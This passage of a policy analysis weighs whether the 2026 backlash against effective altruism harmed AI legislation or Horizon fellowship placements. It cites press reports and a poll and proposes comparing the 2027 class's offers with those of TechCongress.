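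The backlash could also hurt AI legislation directly. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported fears that the attacks would destroy the common ground between the parties on AI rules. Even a small drop in a bill's chance of passing could outweigh a fellow's contribution to it. In the earlier invented example, the fellow's expected contribution was 0.0032 of a provision. If opponents used the fellow's funding to cut the bill's chance of passing from 5 to 4 percent, the expected loss would be 0.01 for every provision in the bill, about three times the fellow's contribution.

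There is little sign that this happened in the autumn of 2026. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and notes that anti-AI feeling seemed to grow after the campaign began. The chip export bills gained support from leaders of both parties, and the Nvidia scandal changed the bills' prospects far more than any argument about effective altruism did. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the movement's leaders said it was growing again by November, but attendance at its conferences doesn't show whether a Republican senator would still accept a Horizon fellow.

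The 2027 class will start approaching offices in April. Horizon could then compare the number of offers from Republican offices and executive agencies with the year before. TechCongress would be a useful comparison for Congress, because the change in control of Congress could reduce offers at both programmes, while a fall at Horizon alone would suggest that its association with effective altruism had put offices off.
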